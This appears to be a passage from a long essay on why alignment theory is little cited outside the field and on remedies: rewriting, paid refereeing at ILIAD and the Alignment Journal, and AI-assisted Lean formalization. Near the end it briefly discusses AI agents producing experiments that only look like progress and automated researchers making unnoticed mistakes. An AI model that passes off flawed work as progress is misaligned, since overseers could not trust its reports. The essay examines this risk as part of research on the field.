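Eight of the ten papers draw on alignment work, and people outside the field wrote three of those eight. None of the three uses an alignment theorem as a step in a proof. Chen and colleagues come closest, since they took a formal model as well as a problem from alignment work. Every paper that extends alignment results or reuses their technical machinery has at least one author from inside the field.

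These are prominent examples, so a random sample would probably contain more passing mentions. "Outside" is also a loose label, because public programmes that fund AI safety research helped pay for two of the three outside papers, and Thorstad was writing about AI risk.

### Uses that leave no citation

A search for citations of the learning theory papers on infra-Bayesianism would miss the best-documented outside reference to the theory, by Liell-Cock and Staton, because they cite forum posts. Google Scholar doesn't count citations of those posts. The COLT paper doesn't credit the 2020 sequence, and people who learn a theory from a rewrite may cite only the rewrite.

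Forum posts make up a large share of what alignment researchers write. Of the 358 web pages in Riedel and Deibel's database, 161 came from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, though the pages were picked rather haphazardly. Safety organizations produced 73 formal papers on technical safety in 2019 and 50 in 2020, but with papers from elsewhere and web pages added, the total rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the drop in formal papers and warned against strong conclusions, but if any researchers switched to blog posts in 2020, their new work would be missing from citation databases.

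Riedel and Deibel suggested using upvotes and comments to find the most notable posts, which would at least measure attention. Counting the posts on a subject would be worse. For example, LessWrong's tag for "Logical Induction", the theory by Garrabrant and colleagues, includes Kosoy's announcement of a paper on infra-Bayesian decision theory, but also a post that treats morality as a Nash equilibrium and another on a "Fundamental Circularity Theorem".

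A more basic reason MIRI collected few citations in this period is that by 2020 it kept its research private by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 entries in the database were papers it had released as preprints years before. Outsiders could not have cited the private research, however clearly MIRI wrote it.

### Too many differences at once

No two of the main works in the case studies differ only in notation:

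| Work | Public since | Published in | Authors' base | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | 2004 | Economics journal | University | Game theory |
| Barasz and colleagues | 2014 | Preprint | MIRI and associates | Logic and game theory |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | 2016 | Preprint, with a short version at TARK | MIRI | Partly invented |
| 2018 debate paper | 2018 | Preprint | OpenAI | Complexity theory |
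| Turner and colleagues | 2019 | NeurIPS | Mostly universities | Reinforcement learning |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | 2023 | ICML | Google DeepMind | Complexity theory |
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | 2024 | Machine learning journal | Alignment research | Learning theory |
| Appel and Kosoy | 2025 | COLT | Alignment research | Learning theory |
| Wentworth and Lorell | 2025 | Preprint | Independent | Probability theory, with unusual diagrams |

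The debate papers use familiar terms, but they also came from famous companies, and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the first, now runs Anthropic. Wentworth and Lorell list their LessWrong profiles where most authors would name a university. If more people cite debate than natural latents, the reason could be any of these differences or the seven years between the first debate paper and the natural latents work.

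Large laboratories may also cite themselves. *What holds AI safety together?* looked at 200 papers and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most, but that they were less central to the network of collaboration than leading universities. Researchers who write mostly with colleagues at their own laboratory can cite its papers many times before anyone elsewhere has read them. The study considered adding citations to its map of the field but found no sensible way to do it.

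The way citing papers use the work slightly favours the explanation that uptake is weak because the work lacks a link to an existing field. Complexity theorists adopted debate, and game theorists adopted program equilibrium, because each group recognized a problem of its own kind. Sharing a field's vocabulary seems to help much less when the work doesn't also share the field's problems. The power-seeking theorem used the vocabulary of a very large field, but it addressed a question that few people in that field were asking.

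Invented notation is a weaker explanation, because people in or near alignment wrote the main extensions of both logical induction, which has a lot of it, and the power-seeking paper, which has very little. Turner provides some support for doubt about importance as an explanation, since he obviously understood his own theorem. The citing papers provide almost no evidence about the effects of length or refereeing. There are so few outside papers that two or three new ones could change this ranking of explanations.

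Kosoy's work may eventually allow a better comparison, because her fame and affiliation are much the same for the old and new versions. If learning theorists use her bandit theorems in their own proofs by about 2030 but still ignore her 2020 posts, the restatement as a whole will have made a difference.

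## Rewriting, refereeing and automated checking as remedies

Some researchers have tried to bring more users to alignment theory by rewriting difficult theories, and others by starting proceedings and a journal that pay referees. In 2026, AI agents also became good enough to turn long proofs into Lean code within days.

### Research debt

Chris Olah and Shan Carter made the case for rewriting in a 2017 essay, "Research Debt". Olah had been one of the advisers reviewing MIRI's papers the year before. Researchers tend to publish an idea once it works, before anyone has found the best examples, notation or order of explanation. Olah and Carter compared this unfinished work to a debt, because it leaves every later reader with extra work. The debt includes poor exposition, half-digested ideas, bad notation and the number of papers. They called the remedy distillation. In their view, it can take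 as much effort and understanding as the original discovery but earns much less credit.

Rewriting a paper takes time once but can save time for every reader. Suppose 100 hours of rewriting saves each reader five hours. The rewrite saves 5,000 hours if the paper has 1,000 readers, but only 50 if it has ten, which is less time than the rewriting took. Many alignment theories have closer to ten serious readers than 1,000, so a rewrite usually has to attract new readers to be worth the effort.

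John Wentworth made a similar appeal in "Call For Distillers" (2022), asking people who had the technical background to read dense alignment research to rewrite it for others. A year later, Jenner, Lang and Chan did this for Wentworth's theory of abstraction, and infra-Bayesianism has had many such rewrites. But these rewriters first had to master someone else's theory, which authors don't have to do when they rewrite their own work.

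### Two bits and their XOR

In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, published a theory of causation called finite factored sets. Researchers usually study causation with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly affects. These graphs work badly when one variable is an exact function of others, such as an object's position in a photograph, which is determined by the pixels. Garrabrant wanted a theory that covers such cases and lets researchers infer from data which variables come first.

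Suppose someone flips two possibly biased coins and records each result as 0 or 1, along with the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the 2021 version, every variable is a partition, a division of the set of outcomes {00, 01, 10, 11} into groups. The first bit divides it into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. A *factorization* is a collection of partitions such that, whichever group is picked from each, the picked groups share exactly one outcome. The two bits form a factorization. For example, "first bit 0" and "second bit 1" share only 01.

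The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The first bit's history contains only the first factor, while the XOR's history contains both. One variable comes before another if its history is strictly contained in the other's, so each bit comes before the XOR.

In December 2024 Garrabrant and five co-authors restated the theory as "factored space models". An outcome is now a pair of numbers (a, b), and a variable is a function of the pair.

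| | Finite factored sets (2021) | Factored space models (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | The set {00, 01, 10, 11} | The product {0, 1} × {0, 1} |
| Factors | Two partitions of that set | Coordinates 1 and 2 |
| First bit | {00, 01} and {10, 11} | X(a, b) = a |
| XOR | {00, 11} and {01, 10} | Z(a, b) = a XOR b |
| History of the XOR | Both partitions | {1, 2} |
| How the two bits are related | Orthogonal | Structurally independent |

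The main theorem is similar in both versions. Two variables share no factor exactly when they are statistically independent for every possible bias of the coins. Checking only one bias could miss the factor that the XOR shares with the first bit. If the second coin is fair, the XOR is 1 half the time whatever the first bit is, so the two are independent. If the second coin gives a 1 only 20% of the time, the XOR is 1 in 20% of cases when the first bit is 0 and in 80% when it is 1.

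Anyone who has taken a probability course has seen products and functions used in this way. The 2024 paper also presents its theorem as a generalization of a standard result about causal graphs, so specialists can see how it relates to existing work. Holger Dell, a co-author, is a theoretical computer scientist from outside alignment.

However, the partitions made it easier to see that the four outcomes have three natural factorizations: the two bits, the first bit and the XOR, or the second bit and the XOR. Partitions treat all three alike, whereas writing an outcome as (a, b) favours the first. This matters when inferring which variable came first. Suppose the first bit is 1 with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2, and an observer records only the first bit and the XOR. The two are correlated, and a causal graph could have the arrow pointing either way. Garrabrant's method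 also uses variables computed from these two, including the second bit, which is independent of the first bit but not of the XOR. Unless that is a coincidence, the first bit came before the XOR.

The rewrite hasn't fully replaced the original, even among Garrabrant's colleagues. In 2025 Abram Demski used finite factored sets in a paper on decision theory. According to the Alignment journal's founders, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed it, warned readers that the formalism was dense. He thought the paper was useful for its concepts. Plainer notation wouldn't address his other caution, that readers who wanted surprising mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

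### Nine papers in eight months

Olah and Carter's essay appeared in *Distill*, a journal devoted to clear explanation, which stopped publishing in 2021 after its volunteer editors struggled with burnout. The organizers of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, saw *Distill* as both an inspiration and a warning when they started their own proceedings. They wanted to combine a journal's careful reading with a forum's speed. They saw a lot of truth in academics' complaint that alignment researchers reinvent known results, and in alignment researchers' complaint that academia is unacceptably slow.

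The first issue of the ILIAD conference proceedings took more than eight months, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), though the organizers thought it should take two at most. It had nine papers from the 2024 conference, which about 120 people attended. Everyone who submitted a paper was asked to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organizers were inexperienced, found the work a burden and had trouble applying a consistent standard. They had worried most about getting enough submissions, but that was not a problem.

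Random assignment works especially badly in a field where few people can check any given proof. Suppose only three of the other 24 authors understand the framework a paper uses. If the organizers pick two of the 24 at random as reviewers, there is about a 76% chance that neither understands it.

For the 2025 conference, the organizers offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also introduced the reviewer abstract, a public summary that a reviewer writes for another $100. It describes a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, to help readers decide whether to read the paper. Refereeing cost about $850 per paper. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors. The conference deadline may explain the early speed just as well as the payments do.

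Reviewer abstracts contain criticisms that authors seldom make of their own work. The reviewer of one paper on neural networks called it "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Another wrote that a paper on how AI abilities grow with scale was "somewhat heavy on algebra relative to intuition", and that nothing in its model learns. Few authors disputed these abstracts, though the organizers had expected them to. A reviewer abstract is also a short distillation of the paper by someone who has just worked to understand it.

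### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is a permanent version of this experiment. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October 2026, in the post *The Alignment Journal*, that it was open for submissions. Once submissions were open, its home page listed four papers under review and none published. The papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. This shortage is unsurprising for a new journal, but two of the papers, both containing theorems, had no reviewers.

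The founders suggested paying $100 per review plus $20 a page, doubling the total for excellent work and adding bonuses for speed and for writing the reviewer abstract. A reviewer who delivered an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600, or $30 an hour if the review took the 20 hours that Gillen and Harwood spent on the resampling proof.

The page count would exclude appendices, where theorists usually put their proofs. "Logical Induction" has 78 pages before its appendices, so a standard review would earn $1,660. The reviewer would get nothing extra for the 49 or more pages that contain most of the proofs, the part most in need of checking. The founders know that long appendices are a problem, and may count them differently. Some qualified reviewers also can't be paid. The UK's AI Security Institute has funded and carried out much of the recent work on debate, but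 its employees generally can't accept a fee, though they could ask the journal to donate it.

Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. If the journal accepts the paper, the reviewers' names become public by default. Researchers can also volunteer to review any paper on the site. Volunteering could matter more than the payments, because Gillen and Harwood found the error only after choosing the paper themselves.

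The Alignment Journal also accepts kinds of work that have earned theorists little credit. It welcomes counterexamples, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. It also takes papers that translate or synthesize existing work without new results, so a good rewrite could be published in its own right. Every submission must already be on a standard preprint server, which makes it easier to cite than a forum post. Vanessa Kosoy is one of the eight senior editors, and the advisers include Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving.

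Editors will also have an AI system that looks for errors they can confirm from a paragraph or two. If it proves accurate, the journal may return flawed papers to their authors automatically. Reviewers will see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first judgment. The best evidence that such reports are useful comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that produced one for each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions for less than $1 each. In a survey that the Alignment Journal's founders summarize, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and importance. Outside experts who read MIRI's papers complained mostly about importance, so an AI referee might have missed their main objection.

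A more promising use of AI may be finding reviewers. Existing software matches papers to people partly by who cites whom, so it can't connect two communities that study the same thing in different words and never cite each other. A language model might detect that the subject is the same. Given Slepnev's posts on cooperating programs, such a model could have suggested Tennenholtz as a reviewer.

A journal for alignment could also keep theory away from the people its authors most want to reach, because they can't publish the same paper in another journal or at a conference. Appel and Kosoy took their work to COLT, which put it in front of learning theorists, whereas the Alignment Journal would have put it mainly in front of alignment researchers. The ILIAD organizers sensibly addressed this in their proceedings by favouring papers that no other venue could review much better. If the journal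 does the same, it will help theories that have no established field, but its referees will still have to learn each theory's vocabulary.

### The price of a formal proof

In 1998, Thomas Hales gave a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales started a project in 2003 to remove the remaining doubt by formalizing the proof, and he and a large team finished it in 2014.

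In 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, formalized another difficult theorem, Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 resolution of singularities, in about a week. A *singularity* is a point where a shape isn't smooth, such as the crossing in a figure eight. Hironaka proved that many shapes defined by polynomial equations have a smooth counterpart that matches them everywhere except at such points. The theorem is a basic tool of singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn.

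Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution formalized a proof in Lean. One researcher and AI agents wrote a 112-page plan that divided the proof into small steps and closely followed the published mathematics. An agent then managed others that worked out details, wrote Lean code and checked that the project was on track. They produced about 600,000 lines of Lean for an estimated $135,000 in computing costs, or about 23 cents a line. The team has already used the code to extend parts of singular learning theory.

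That amount would pay for refereeing about 45 papers at the Alignment Journal's planned average of $3,000. Most alignment theorems are much easier than Hironaka's and should cost far less to formalize. Irving's Lean proof for debate and Lorell's for natural latents were each mostly one person's work. But the Resolution team had a published proof to follow and definitions that mathematicians had agreed on for decades, which a theorist with a rough argument and a new definition of "agent" does not have.

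The same is true of the most famous recent example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) notes that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 and wrote the proof in Lean, which already had a trusted formal statement of it.

### Resolution's bet on theory

Geoffrey Irving is Resolution's chief scientist. His co-founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on singular learning theory, and others from the research group Timaeus and the AI Security Institute. The organization launched in 2026 as Sequent and soon received a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder that gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. The grant guarantees $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two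 years, which may be as many as worked on most of the field's theoretical agendas in 2025.

Some of Resolution's founders previously ran the Alignment Project, the British programme that has distributed about £30 million among outside researchers. Resolution will instead gather many of its own researchers in Berkeley. Its founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, which would leave time for only a few exchanges between separate organizations that share ideas every six months. Colleagues in the same building can explain a half-finished theory on a whiteboard, so they have less need to write it up for outsiders. This can lead to research that outsiders cannot read, as MIRI's private research shows, but Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly unless a result could be dangerous.

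The Resolution founders want to automate as much research as they can, and they think theory is easier to automate safely than experiments alone. An AI agent can easily produce an experiment that looks like progress, whereas a proof is either valid or not. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they plan to test ideas with both. If each test lets through a fifth of the bad ideas and their errors are independent, the two together let through only one in 25.

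They don't expect this plan to prove that any neural network is safe, and their theorems will describe simplified cases. They say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems aren't yet as good at it as the best human researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. He debated Irving at the third ILIAD conference in August 2026, and *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying that aligning a superintelligence is probably beyond the reach of existing human institutions. Irving strongly disagreed.

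### Mistakes that pass every check

Resolution's founders cite a warning from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) that on tasks people find hard to judge, an automated researcher can make mistakes that nobody notices. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on a kind of task where this is less of a problem. The agents had to reduce ten known faults, such as deception, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

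In automated theory work, Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions more reliably than any benchmark could, but people still have to judge the definitions. Suppose agents prove 100 theorems about safe behaviour, and only ten use definitions that capture what safety requires. Lean accepts all 100 because the proofs are valid. A reviewer who recognizes a bad definition 80% of the time rejects 72 of the other 90 and accepts 18. Even if the reviewer also accepts all ten good theorems, nearly two-thirds of the accepted theorems have bad definitions.

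Making proofs easier to produce makes this worse unless reviewing gets easier too. It also weakens Resolution's argument for testing ideas twice, because a researcher with the wrong idea of safety may use it to design both the experiment and the theorem, and the two tests would then fail on the same ideas.

Some alignment theorists have a different objection to automated checking, which would hold even if every definition were right. They work through proofs to learn which assumptions matter and what to try next, and they can't learn this from a Lean certificate. In *Resolutions*, posted on 6 December, the mathematicians Bhatt and Kollár (2026) released a Lean proof they had received anonymously. It extends the resolution of singularities to number systems where the problem had long been open. The code has about 4.5 million lines and took several days to compile. Dividing it into 1,000-line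 pieces, one per reader, would require about 4,500 readers, none of whom would understand the whole argument.

Bhatt and Kollár also posted explanations of some of the results, which a language model had written by reading the code. They had only glanced at the explanations and didn't guarantee that these matched the proof. The anonymous sender had created an enormous amount of what Olah and Carter call research debt, and the explanations could at best reduce part of it. Still, mathematicians now know the theorem is true, so they can look for a shorter proof without worrying that the theorem is false.

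Jess Riedel, one of the Alignment Journal's managing editors, imagines a future in which researchers explain their ideas to a language model that writes the paper, and readers use their own models to read it. A learning theorist could then ask for infra-Bayesianism to be explained in terms of bandits, and an economist in terms of ambiguity. Invented notation would matter much less, but errors might become harder to track down because readers of the same paper would have read different texts.
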